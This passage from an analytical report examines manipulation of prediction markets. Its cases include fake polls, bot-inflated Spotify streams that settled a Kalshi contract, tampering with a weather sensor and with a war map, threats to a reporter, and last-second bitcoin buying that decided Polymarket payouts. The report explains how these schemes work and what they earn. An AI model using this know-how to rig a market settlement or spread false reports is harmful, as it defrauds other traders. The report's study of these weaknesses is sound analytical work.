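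This leaves out people who believed in a long cover-up. A well-known trader called Domer bet against the March contract partly because it required confirmation from official sources or credible reporting, which Domer didn't expect to see even if Netanyahu had gone. Someone who expected the truth to emerge in the summer would have bought the year-end contract instead. But other news could have raised that contract's price too. Israel was due to hold an election by October, and the war had made its politics much less predictable. Polymarket's users had also become far more interested in the region, placing $425.4 million in bets on geopolitics in the week ending March 1, up from $163.9 million a week earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026). PolyPulse put the year-end contract's liquidity at only $29,700, so a few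 buyers could have moved its price several points. War and election news probably explain more of the rise than the rumour does.

One large bet became part of the rumour when people on X shared it as a sign that somebody had inside information. A new Polymarket account had bought $177,000 worth of "yes" shares in the March contract at 4.7 cents, according to Briefly's *Fake or real, the "inside traders" on Polymarket are great engagement bait*. CoinDesk's article gives the stake as $151,000 and says the trader was down by about $26,000. The two reports agree if $151,000 was the shares' value after the loss, which would put the price at about 4 cents. So although the bet attracted plenty of attention, few traders were willing to follow it at a higher price.

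CoinDesk is right that the March price was a good guide to the truth, but it wasn't independent of other evidence, because traders could read the same denials and fact-checks as everyone else. The equivalent contract on Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, also responded correctly when he died. It had traded between 25% and 50% in January and February, and went to 100% when state television confirmed his death in the strikes of February 28.

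### Fake polls

Traders have suspected fake polls for years. In 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in a possible Senate race in Michigan. Harry Enten of the news site FiveThirtyEight doubted that the firm was genuine. He suspected that bettors on PredictIt, then a leading US political betting market, had invented the poll to move prices there, but this has not been confirmed.

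The fake polls of August 2026 are better documented, because their author confessed. A previously unknown organisation called Median Strategies published three polls that month. They showed Francesca Hong leading by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Joe Lombardo leading by five points in the race for governor of Nevada, and Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, leading Nithya Raman by about 12 points. Bass shared the Los Angeles poll as evidence of momentum, and the California Post and other outlets reported it. On August 17, Median admitted to the Los Angeles Times that it had invented the numbers, and called the project a "short-term social experiment".

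Specialists had been more careful than the mayor. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which both keep databases of polls, left Median's polls out after it didn't reply to their requests for basic information. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne conceded that the polls might have been included if Median had given plausible answers. In another case, a pollster in Florida's primary for governor admitted to moving some respondents from the candidate they had chosen to another because the results didn't match its view of the race, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Traders have less time to check a poll than the people who run databases, because the price may move while they wait for an answer.

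Kalshi used the episode as an advertisement. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* quotes its spokesman as saying that election markets were "a filter for misinformation" and that prices had "barely reacted at all". The price data partly support this. Peoples and colleagues report that a "yes" contract on Bass on Kalshi rose from about 63 cents to 65 within 15 minutes of Median's post. Dayen, in The American Prospect, reports that it rose from 64.3 cents to 65.9 and later peaked at 67.2 before falling on news of the hoax.

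Odds give a better idea than prices of how seriously traders took the poll. At 64.3 cents, the odds on Bass were 64.3 to 35.7, or 1.80 to 1. At 65.9 cents, they were 1.93 to 1, which is 7% higher. Assuming the poll caused the whole rise, traders treated it as only 7% more likely to appear if Bass was going to win than if she was going to lose. They gave it very little weight, which is sensible for a poll from a firm with no record. But this doesn't show that Kalshi's traders had detected a fake. They might have responded just as little to a genuine poll from an obscure firm three months before the vote, and nobody has compared the two.

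Polymarket's price moved more. Dayen found the Bass contract at about 61 cents the day before the poll and at 70 early on August 17, shortly before the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax, which is an increase of about half in the implied odds. Some of the rise may have been Polymarket's price catching up with Kalshi's, which started three cents higher. But Polymarket's price peaked about three cents above Kalshi's highest, so catching up can't explain the whole rise. Other news during those four days might explain the rest, and neither Dayen nor Peoples and colleagues tried to separate its effect from the poll's. Kalshi's claim is therefore fair for its own prices but less so for Polymarket's.

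Traders on Polymarket noticed the poll. A typical trade on the race had been under $10 in the days before the post. Six minutes after it, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts in Bass's favour. The accounts may have belonged to 20 people who had seen the same post, to one person with several wallets, or to programs that watch for new polls.

People can have motives for inventing a poll other than profiting from a prediction market, although Dayen argues that nobody would. Campaigns like good polls, as Bass's reaction showed, and some people enjoy fooling journalists. Dayen concedes that the records show no obvious large purchase on Bass followed by a sale. Median's author, a 21-year-old man whom the Guardian identified, denied betting on any of the races. Kalshi checked his account and found no such trades, according to two people who spoke anonymously to NPR. A Polymarket employee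 told NPR that the man didn't appear to have an account there, but that is weaker evidence, because people can trade on the offshore platform without giving a name.

The scheme would have made little money in any case. Someone who bought 10,000 "yes" shares on Kalshi at 64.3 cents and sold them all at the peak would have made $290 on $6,430, before fees. On Polymarket, buying the same number of shares at 61 cents and selling them at 70 would have made $900, but the seller would have needed $7,000 from buyers who usually spent less than $10 at a time.

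Peoples and colleagues detected no effect on prices from Median's other two polls. In Wisconsin, this is probably because traders already strongly favoured Hong, who went on to lose, so a poll that also favoured Hong had little room to push the price higher.

There seems to be no documented case of a fabricated leak or data dump moving a prediction market, although one might seem more promising than a fake poll because leaks are supposed to be hard to verify. The closest case is the forged screenshots of Netanyahu's account, which were part of a rumour that had little effect on the March contract's price. Alethea's *How real-money prediction markets on Polymarket and Kalshi* describes stories about prominent bets spreading online, but doesn't connect a forged document with a change in price.

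### Why some falsehoods moved prices

Traders reacted fastest when the news seemed to come from a source that would know. The Associated Press and SEC posts appeared on their real accounts, and anyone who paused to check risked trading too late. Median had no established reputation. The tariff headline caused the biggest swing, even though it had no clear source. It helped that Fox News had asked Hassett about a pause that morning, that investors badly wanted one, and that CNBC and Reuters soon made the report more credible by repeating it.

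Traders also believed false reports more readily when the story was likely. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds a day after the false announcement, and Trump paused the tariffs two days after the false headline. Traders already thought these decisions might be close, so it took little evidence to convince them that the decisions had been made. The death of a particular prime minister in a particular fortnight was much less likely to begin with, and video of him kept appearing.

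Liquidity gave little protection against false reports that traders widely believed. Moving the S&P 500 by trading alone takes an enormous amount of money, but a single false sentence moved it by 7%. A large order has to use up other traders' offers, whereas a report that everyone believes makes them withdraw those offers and post new ones at a different price. Liquidity matters more when a falsehood convinces only a few people. Their trades are enough to move a very small company's shares, or perhaps Polymarket's contract on the Los Angeles mayor, but would barely move the price in a bigger market.

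A quick, authoritative denial limits how long a false report affects prices, but it comes too late to prevent the jump. In the hijackings and the tariff episode, the White House, the SEC or the Associated Press could deny the report within half an hour. Nobody outside Median could disprove its poll that quickly, because only Median knew whether it had interviewed anyone, so its numbers went unrefuted for four days.

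These cases probably exaggerate how often a falsehood moves a price, because journalists write about the ones that do. Median's Wisconsin and Nevada polls are rare recorded examples that didn't, and they might have gone unnoticed if the mayor of Los Angeles hadn't shared Median's third poll. Small successes are also easy to miss, because few people would investigate why a contract with $5,000 of trading jumped ten points one afternoon and then fell back.

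## Can bots or tampering change the result a market pays on?

A false record in the source a platform uses to settle a contract can earn more than a false rumour, which makes money only until somebody refutes it. If the record is still in place at settlement, everyone on the winning side collects a full dollar a share, and the platform may let those payments stand even if the source corrects its figures the next day.

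In the earlier worked example, a manipulator who spent $250 on 450 "yes" shares gained $69 if the false report worked. Someone who could make the resolution source report "yes" would collect $450 for the same shares, a gain of $200. Because the shares cost about 56 cents each, tampering that only raised the chance of a "yes" from 50% to about 56% would break even on average, before the cost of the tampering.

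### The Spotify chart of June 29, 2026

In June 2026, Kalshi had a market called "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?" A song's "yes" shares would pay if it topped Spotify's daily US chart even once that month. The fullest account of what happened is by Caleb Davies, a trader who lost $4,500 on the result. In *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains*, Davies (2026) says he had bet against several songs that seemed to have no chance of reaching the top before the month ended.

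On the last weekend of June, Davies noticed that two of those songs, Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" and Drake's "Janice STFU", had gained listeners between Friday and Saturday, when streams usually fall. All of the increase came from the United States. Sunday's figures, which Spotify published on Monday, showed that of the roughly 200 songs on both days' charts, 195 had lost streams and only four had gained, including the same two. On Polymarket, where trades are public, Davies found one account with more than 100,000 shares in Dean and more than 20,000 in Drake.

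Davies sent this evidence to Spotify and Kalshi and asked Kalshi not to pay out until somebody had investigated. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, replied that Kalshi was examining the matter but that the main problem seemed to be with Polymarket. Davies thought this missed the point, because both platforms relied on the same chart.

Spotify published Monday's chart on Tuesday, June 30, and neither song had won. The top song was Malcolm Todd's "Earrings", whose streams had risen 70% in a day, with the increase again coming entirely from the United States. Davies wrote to Kalshi again. By his account, DeNault replied six hours later that only Spotify could tell whether the streams were genuine, and that others had suggested plausible reasons they might be. Kalshi paid out within minutes of that reply.

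On Wednesday, Spotify removed 523,000 streams from the total for "Earrings". Without them, the song would have been fourth on Monday's chart. Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, reports that updated play counts and charts appeared that day, but Davies says that Spotify never revises a published daily chart. Both can be right if Spotify corrected the song's running total and its later charts but did not change Monday's ranking.

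Other sources confirm the most important parts of this account. Spotify told WIRED that it had found evidence of artificial streaming, according to Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* also reports that Spotify didn't believe the streams came from genuine listeners. Gil quotes a post in which Davies called the result "blatant fraud" on the Tuesday, so Davies was suspicious before Spotify acted. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* confirms that Kalshi paid out before anyone had established the manipulation. The account of the private exchange with DeNault comes from emails that Davies published. Davies wants his money back, but $4,500 is a small sum compared with the estimated $1.2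 million he has earned on these platforms, and he had promoted Kalshi for years, according to Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans*.

Nobody has shown who ran the bots, or that they did it to win a bet. Davies's suspicions about the Polymarket account concern Dean and Drake, and Polymarket had no contract on "Earrings". Anyone who bet on that song used Kalshi, which doesn't publish its customers' trades. The bots could also have been meant to promote the song, which had been in the top five for weeks and which Columbia Records had released to US pop radio in April. Music Business Worldwide reports no suggestion that Todd or his team took part.

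The trading makes betting the more likely motive. Davies reports that open interest in "Earrings" rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the surge, while other songs with little chance attracted no new money. Traders had put the song's chance at only about 2.5% in the preceding week, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*, and people who bought that week made about 20 times their stake, which implies an average price of about 5 cents. If open interest counts each contract at $1, one person who bought every new "yes" share at that price would have made roughly $65,000, minus the cost of the bots. Before the payout, DeNault told Davies that Kalshi saw no evidence of anyone suspiciously benefiting.

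Davies also calculated that the jump was an "11.24 sigma event", with a chance of 1 in 77 octillion. That calculation assumes daily changes in a song's streams follow a bell curve. They don't, because a popular video or a prominent playlist can multiply a song's audience overnight. The surge was still strange, but the calculation is almost no help in judging how likely fraud was.

Kalshi had a reasonable case for paying. The contract paid on Spotify's chart, which ranked "Earrings" first. If a losing trader's complaint could stop a payout, losing traders would complain constantly. But Kalshi had no need to hurry. Davies says Kalshi took three days to pay on Olivia Rodrigo's number one earlier that month, and more than a week to pay on Michael Jackson's. DeNault said that only Spotify could verify the streams, which was a good reason to ask Spotify before paying, and the answer came a day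 later.

Kalshi said publicly that it was in touch with Spotify and investigating. By late July, according to Davies, it had stopped opening new Spotify markets but had not reversed the payout or replied to him. Music Business Worldwide reports that Spotify planned extra checks before publishing its charts. Spotify also asked Kalshi and Polymarket to take its logo off their sites, according to Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026).

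### A thermometer, a map and a reporter

Three other cases involve sources that are even easier to reach than a streaming service. In April 2026, France's national weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about possible tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport after its readings jumped abruptly. Polymarket used that station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The odd readings and the bets that won on them are good reason to suspect tampering, but they don't show who did it or how.

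The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket relied on this map to settle contracts on whether Russia would capture particular towns. In November 2025, around the deadline for a contract on the town of Myrnohrad, the map briefly showed a Russian advance there. The institute removed the change and said that nobody had authorised it. The claim that somebody made the edit to win a bet is an inference from its timing.

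In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed near the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh. Some Polymarket bettors stood to lose if a missile had hit the ground, but not if the object was debris from an interception. Fabian received messages urging him to change his report, and then death threats. He made the threats public and stood by his report. The attempt to influence him is well established, but who sent the messages and how much each sender had bet are less clear.

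### Ten seconds of bitcoin trading

These cases are single incidents, and in most of them somebody noticed a strange record and traced it to a bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by the finance researchers David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, looks at about 16,000 contracts that each paid $1 if the price of bitcoin was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Polymarket launched these contracts on February 12, 2026, and opened a new one every five minutes. The paper's main results run to April 8.

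A holder of "up" shares can make them win by buying enough bitcoin just before the period ends. The price needs to move very little, because it changed by only 0.066% over a typical five-minute period. Polymarket took its settlement price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Even so, a push on Binance, the largest exchange, soon affects the combined price, because traders who profit from price differences keep the exchanges closely in line.

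Dai, Jia and Yu looked for these pushes in Binance's trading records. They took the difference between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of each period and divided it by the typical ten-second difference earlier in the same period. The median ratio was about 0.9. They labelled the top tenth of periods (1,613 of 16,073), where the ratio was 16 or more, as manipulated. They calculated the ratio without using Polymarket's price or which side won, so they couldn't have picked the periods to fit the result.

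Many of the pushes came at night or at weekends, when moving the price is cheap, but the measure divides by earlier trading and so tends to pick out quiet periods anyway. Three other patterns are stronger evidence. The imbalance in the last ten seconds was about 50% larger after the contracts launched than before Polymarket had any contracts of this type. The extra trading was also concentrated in close contests, where it could decide the result. The final surge was 3.9 times as large when Polymarket's price was between 40 and 60 cents as in other periods. In those close contests, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if the buyer wanted to move the price and had learned nothing new about bitcoin.

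The pushes often changed the winner. The table shows how often the less favoured side won, grouped by how confident Polymarket's traders were ten seconds before the end.

| Price of the favoured side | Other side won after a push towards it | Other side won in normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
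| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The last row covers 304 pushes, of which about 104 overturned a result that traders had considered nearly certain. Some of the pushes may not have been deliberate, since a large purchase made for another reason would also move the price and produce more upsets than normal. The comparison shows that heavy trading in the last seconds could change who got paid. The concentration in close contests is better evidence that people intended it.

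Hedging, the most obvious innocent explanation, could account for some of the trading in close contests, but not for all of it. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell Polymarket shares, might have bought bitcoin to protect themselves against losses on "up" shares they had sold. But Dai, Jia and Yu argue that a contract priced above 90 cents barely responds to small changes in bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to protect. The market makers' exposure also built up gradually over the five minutes, whereas the bitcoin purchases came almost entirely at the end.

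### Who gained the $8.2 million?

Dai, Jia and Yu estimate that 821 traders made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, or about $5,100 per period. Retail traders, the category that includes nearly everyone else, lost $7.6 million, and market makers lost $0.6 million. Retail traders lost about $220 per normal period, mostly to market makers, and about $4,700 per manipulated period, mostly to the 821 traders.

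The crypto news site Unchained repeats the $8.2 million figure, but SMU, the Singapore university where Yu teaches, says that roughly $1.28 million passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. That number doesn't match any total in the paper's table of profits and losses, so $8.2 million is the figure to use. Unchained also reports that retail traders bore 93% of the losses, which is their share of the net transfer ($7.6 million of $8.2 million). Their share is 70.5% if losses are added up separately for each period, because the 821 traders also lost money when a push failed.

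The $8.2 million probably overstates what manipulators earned. Binance's records don't identify its customers, so nobody could match bitcoin buyers with Polymarket winners. Dai, Jia and Yu instead counted a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Among 243,000 wallets, some would pass that test by luck, and choosing wallets for their profits pushes up the group's total. The researchers point out that the same wallets only broke even in normal periods, but lucky traders would do that too. The total also doesn't subtract Polymarket's fees or anything the manipulators lost by buying bitcoin at a price they had pushed up.

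A cleaner test would choose the wallets using one month's contracts and then count their profits on the next month's contracts, under the same settlement rule. That would show how much of the money went to people with a repeatable method. This objection is weaker for retail traders' losses, because they were about 20 times larger per period when there was a push. Still, moving the luckiest wallets into another group makes the remaining traders look somewhat worse.

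### Why a longer contract attracted fewer pushes

Polymarket launched a 15-minute version of the contract in October 2025, four months before the five-minute one. Dai, Jia and Yu compared bitcoin trading just before each quarter-hour, when the 15-minute contracts settled, with trading before the other five-minute marks. They subtracted the difference that existed before the 15-minute contracts launched, because some trading programs act on the quarter-hour anyway. The 15-minute contracts raised the imbalance in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contracts, and the price didn't reverse afterwards.

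Their explanation is that a longer period gives bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a last-second push is less likely to decide the result. In their model, each ordinary trade moves the price one step up or down, and the manipulator can add one more step at the end. After an even number of trades, that last step matters only if the ups and downs have exactly cancelled out. If well-informed traders make one trade in five, the model gives a 48% chance of this after two trades, 20% after ten and 1% after a hundred.

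The length of the contract may not explain the whole difference. If bitcoin's price moves at random, tripling the time makes its typical distance from the starting price only about 1.7 times as large, so near-ties should become about 40% rarer. The effect on trading fell by much more. A moderate drop in opportunities may be enough to make the scheme not worth running. But the 15-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract existed, when fewer people may have thought of trying the scheme.

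In August 2026, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, which soon covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price. In the 11 weeks before the change, 27% of pushes against a side priced at 90 cents or more succeeded. In an 11-week period afterwards, 2.5% did, barely above the 2.0% of normal periods in which the less favoured side won.

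The extra bitcoin trading in close contests also disappeared. This supports the charge of manipulation, because people trading bitcoin for ordinary reasons wouldn't care how Polymarket calculated its settlement price. Dai, Jia and Yu found little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price throughout the 60 seconds. They also followed 921 wallets that their test had flagged as manipulators before the change. The wallets' combined profit fell from $3,168 per manipulated period to $6. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since traders chosen for good results usually do worse later.

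### When token holders decide

A payout can also be wrong when nobody has altered a record, because people have to interpret the evidence. In December 2025, Polymarket's $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files that year resolved to "yes", although CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* found no declassification order. After two proposed answers were disputed, the question went to holders of UMA's cryptocurrency, whose votes count in proportion to how much of it they own. A large holder could therefore bet on a contract and then vote on its result. CryptoSlate's headline implies that this happened, but the article doesn't show how, or whether, the large traders voted. Its main evidence is late buying, including a $615,000 order at 99.8 cents that stood to earn about $1,230. Somebody who expected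 a "yes" vote could have made the same trade without influencing the result. CryptoSlate also mentions earlier disputes over President Zelensky's clothing and a US deal for Ukrainian minerals, and says that Polymarket described one of the decisions as wrong. The vote usually takes about two days, which leaves time for argument but doesn't remove the conflict of interest if voters have bet on the answer.

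### What makes a source vulnerable

In each of the chart, sensor and map cases, one organisation's figures decided the payout. Struct reproduces the rules of a similar Polymarket contract on Spotify's weekly chart, which name Spotify as the only source. To change the result, someone only has to get a false figure past that one organisation. More sources help only if an error in one doesn't spread to the others. Chainlink combined prices from many exchanges, but those prices moved together, so pushing the price on one exchange was often enough. News reports have the same weakness if a dozen outlets all rely on one reporter for what happened in a field near Beit Shemesh.

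The length of the measurement period matters as much. The bitcoin contracts originally depended on the price at a single moment, and the Paris contracts on the highest reading of the day, which a few minutes of false heat can raise. If a sensor reads 4 degrees too high for ten minutes, the day's maximum may rise by 4 degrees, while its average rises by less than 0.03. Kalshi's Spotify market required only one day at the top of the chart, although Music Business Worldwide describes it as a market on the most-streamed song of the month. A monthly market would have been much harder to manipulate, because half a million false streams were enough to win a single day, but holding a similar lead for a month could take about 30 times as many.

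Even a short wait before settlement might have exposed two of these errors. Spotify removed the false streams a day after Kalshi paid, and the institute soon restored its map. Waiting would have made no difference to the bitcoin contracts, because the price at the deadline was a real price at which people had traded. For Fabian, a longer wait could have been worse, because while a contract remains open to dispute, the people who stand to lose have a reason to keep threatening the person whose report could decide it.

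## Why might a market resist manipulation, and when does the argument fail?

When a trader pushes a price away from what the evidence supports, better-informed traders can profit by taking the other side. Their trades bring the price back, and the manipulator loses money. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a market should even become more accurate when people know that somebody may be trying to manipulate it.

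### How a manipulator might improve prices

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) bases its argument on a model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In the model's simplest form, an informed trader knows what a contract is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as hedging or overconfidence. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at the contract's expected value given that total. The informed trader makes money because the market maker can't distinguish informed orders from noise traders' orders.

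Hanson and Oprea modeled a manipulator who wants to make money but also wants the price to be near a private target. The penalty for missing the target is proportional to the square of the gap between it and the price. The other traders are uncertain about the target. Under these assumptions, the average target has no effect on prices, and a more unpredictable target can make prices more accurate on average.

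The average target drops out because the market maker allows for it. Suppose the manipulator knows nothing about the event and chooses an order that maximises expected profit minus *k(p − t)²*, where *p* is the price, *t* is the target and *k* is how much the manipulator cares about hitting it. In the one-round version of Kyle's model, the manipulator's order then differs from what the market maker expected by

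*k(t − t̄) / (1 + kλ)*

where *t̄* is the average target and *λ* is how far each extra share moves the price. Only this difference affects the price. If everyone expects a campaign to want its candidate's price 10 points higher, and it does, the campaign buys a lot of shares and moves nothing. A campaign that didn't care about the price would see it fall too low, because the market maker would subtract a push that never came.

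Accuracy can improve because the manipulator's losses pay for other people's research. Take a contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of a candidate's vote. Before anyone trades, its price is typically wrong by 10 cents, and noise traders' orders typically add up to 1,000 shares in one direction or the other. A manipulator's unpredictable orders double that to 2,000. The standard solution of Kyle's model, with one or more traders who have the same information, gives these figures:

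| Informed traders | Each earns without the manipulator | Each earns with the manipulator | Typical price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $100 | 7.1 cents |
| 2 | $24 | $47 | 5.8 cents |
| 3 | $14 | $29 | 5.0 cents |

Suppose it costs $30 to find out how much support the candidate really has. Without the manipulator, only one trader will do so, because if a second did too, each would earn $24, less than the research costs. With the manipulator, two traders will do it, and the typical error falls from 7.1 cents to 5.8. For a given number of informed traders, the error is the same with or without the manipulator, because they scale up their orders to match the extra noise. If the research costs $48, only one trader does it either way, so the manipulator doesn't change the error. Hanson and Oprea therefore claim only that manipulators can improve accuracy.

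Kyle's model seems a reasonable starting point. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) found that it fits data from real prediction markets. But the model has no manipulator, so the fit is little evidence for or against Hanson and Oprea's version, which adds one.

Their result is also about averages. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the theory, Hanson accepts that a particular purchase can move a price if other traders think the buyer might know something. He claims that prices are more accurate on average across all the manipulators and all the information that traders might face, but adds that this isn't "an absolute guarantee". Even if he is right, the price a newspaper quotes on a given evening may be wrong.

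### Enough money, for long enough

Informed traders in Kyle's model can place orders of any size because they are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average profit and not about how much they might lose. Hanson and Oprea (2004) stated this assumption in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, an earlier version of the paper. A post on the Bayesian Investor blog, *manipulating futures markets* (2004), called the assumption unrealistic. Hanson replied that he had thin markets in mind, where people trade amounts far below their total wealth and so have little reason to worry about risk.

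That may be true of a market with a few thousand dollars in it, but only if people with money can enter and think it's worth their time. *prediction market manipulation* (2010), a blog post about the New Zealand market iPredict, points out that prices can stay wrong for a very long time when liquidity is low and users can't make large deposits. Small stakes also discourage research. In a model by the economist Siemroth, the traders who pay for information include those with the most money at stake, because they have more to lose from a bad decision. If each trader has only $50 to bet, spending $30 on research is unlikely to be worthwhile for any of them.

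Hanson's reply works less well for large markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites a French trader who bet $45 million on Trump on Polymarket in 2024. Few people could take the other side of a bet that size without worrying about risk.

To study such traders, Smart and colleagues simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. In each period, the ordinary traders receive their own imperfect readings of the true state of the race and bet accordingly. The whale always believes the same wrong number. Once the market settles, the price is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by how much money they have. The error is therefore

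*price error = ρ(W − η)*

where *ρ* is the whale's share of all the money, *W* is what the whale thinks the contract is worth and *η* is its true value.

Smart and colleagues conclude that a whale needs about 40% of the money, or about 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error. That figure assumes the whale overvalues the contract by only 10 points, which moves the price by 4 points. A manipulator who bets as if "yes" were certain in an even race overvalues the contract by 50 points, and by the same formula needs only 8% of the money to cause the same error. In the many markets that attract a few thousand dollars over their whole life, that could be a few hundred dollars.

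In the simulation, well-informed traders earned more when the whale was present, which supports one part of Hanson and Oprea's argument. But the simulation can't test whether those earnings improve accuracy. Smart and colleagues fixed the number of traders and their expertise at the start, so nobody could respond to the whale by doing more research or joining the market. In laboratory experiments with real people, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could destroy the information in prices, which gives some reason to doubt the argument.

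Even traders with enough money may have better uses for it if the payout is far off. A trader who buys "no" at 45 cents after a manipulator pushes "yes" from 50 cents to 55 expects a return of 11%. That is excellent over two weeks but poor over three years, especially with an even chance of losing the whole stake. The trader could sell earlier if the price recovered, but that depends on other traders correcting it. Unlike shares, event contracts pay out on a known date or event whatever their price, so a patient trader doesn't need the rest of the market to agree.

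### A push or news?

A trader who sees a price jump also has to decide whether the buyer knows something. The people who took the other side of the French trader's bet on Trump in 2024 faced this decision. Trump won, so anyone who dismissed the bet as a mistake and held "no" until the end lost money.

When an unknown buyer moves a price, other traders should usually reverse part of the move. Suppose the buyer pushes the price from 50% to 60%, and other traders think there is a 30% chance that the buyer has good evidence for 60% and a 70% chance that the buyer has none. Their best estimate is then 53%. That price is 3 points too high if the buyer was a manipulator and 7 points too low if the buyer was informed. Across many such jumps the errors cancel out, as Hanson says they should, but a manipulator has still raised this price by 3 points.

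Suspicion can also stop real information from reaching the price. Chen, Gao and colleagues studied markets in which a trader may have an outside reason to want a particular price. If that reason would be strong enough, and other traders can't tell whether it exists, they can't infer from the trades what the trader knows. This seems to contradict Hanson and Oprea, who argue that uncertainty about the manipulator helps. The results probably differ because Hanson and Oprea allow other traders to find the information themselves. Traders can do that when the question is who leads in Ohio, but it is much harder when the question is what one official has decided.

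Rasooly and Rozzi, who pushed prices on Manifold, also built a model of how a market recovers from such a push. In the model, 11 traders with 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100% trade with an automated market maker that holds 1,000 shares of each kind. An outsider spends about 106 units to move the price from 50% to 55%. On average, the price falls back only about 40% of the way, to about 53%, even though no trader has changed their mind.

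The price doesn't fully recover because somebody has to take the other side of the outsider's bet, and risk-averse traders will do that only while "yes" is somewhat overpriced. If the price returned to 50%, each trader would want the same position they held before the push, so nobody would take the other side. When there are more traders, each needs to take on less risk, and the price recovers further. It also recovers further when traders initially agreed about the probability.

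Rasooly and Rozzi then let traders learn from the price by replacing each belief with

*a × price + (1 − a) × original belief*

where *a* is between 0 and 1. With *a* at one half, a trader who had thought the chance was 40% responds to a price of 55% by raising that estimate to 47.5%, and so bets less against the push. If *a* is 1, everyone believes the price, nobody wants to trade, and the push lasts indefinitely.

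Smart and colleagues used a similar rule for what they call herding and got a milder result. After a shock from a whale with 30% of the money, small and moderate amounts of herding hardly slowed the recovery. Only very strong herding did much damage, slowing the recovery and making the price swing back and forth. Stubborn traders, who are slow to revise their beliefs, also delayed the recovery. Without a whale, though, the price stayed accurate until the average trader was extremely stubborn.

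The two models differ mainly in how often traders receive new information. In Smart and colleagues' simulation, every trader gets a fresh reading of the race in every period. If *h* is the weight a trader gives to the market price and *s* is the trader's stubbornness, the fresh reading has a weight of *(1 − h)(1 − s)*. With *h* at 0.75 and *s* at 0.3, that weight is only 17.5%, but the effect accumulates over 100 periods. Rasooly and Rozzi's traders never receive any new information. A real election market is somewhere in between, with a good poll perhaps once a week. A market on a secret negotiation may get no reliable news until the end.

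We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how long a real distortion would last. Smart and colleagues did compare their market's typical errors, 7 to 30 cents, with the gaps between real market prices and The Economist's election forecasts, and found a similar range. This is a weak test, because very different models could produce errors of that size, and the comparison doesn't involve a known manipulation.

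### When the evidence itself is false

When someone pushes a price down only by trading, other traders' evidence doesn't change. A trader who thought a bill had a 50% chance of passing still has the same reasons to think so, and sees the lower price as a bargain. But a convincing false report changes traders' evidence. A trader who believes a committee has killed the bill sees nothing wrong with a price of 5 cents, and won't correct it however much money they have.

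If the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their money, as in Smart and colleagues' formula, a falsehood that raises the estimates of traders with half the money by 20 points raises the price by 10 points. A whale who overvalued the contract by 20 points would need to own half the money in the market to have the same effect. When Smart and colleagues ran their simulation without a whale, the spread of budgets and the level of risk aversion made little difference to accuracy, but the price became much less accurate when all the traders were biased in the same direction.

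Traders who can show that a report is false, or who simply know it is, can still profit by betting against it, and the more people it fools, the more they can make. But this incentive helps correct the price only if someone can check the report. Anyone near the White House could check the false report of explosions there in 2013, but traders had no way to check Median Strategies' invented polls, however much money they had. Traders can start to reverse an ordinary push on the price at once, but they can't confidently reverse the effect of a false report until somebody has checked the facts.

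Traders could instead discount every report in advance, much as the market maker in Hanson and Oprea's model subtracts the effect it expects manipulation to have. They would then also underreact to true reports, as investors did after the SEC exposed the paid articles on financial websites.

A false report can also mislead people who learn from prices. The first people to believe it buy, and others take the price rise as confirmation, as the people behind the Walter Bloomberg account did during the tariff episode of 2025.

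### When the price changes the outcome

Hanson and Oprea's informed traders can correct a price because the contract's true value stays the same while they trade. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) studies a stock market where the true value can change, because a company's manager uses the share price to decide whether to invest.

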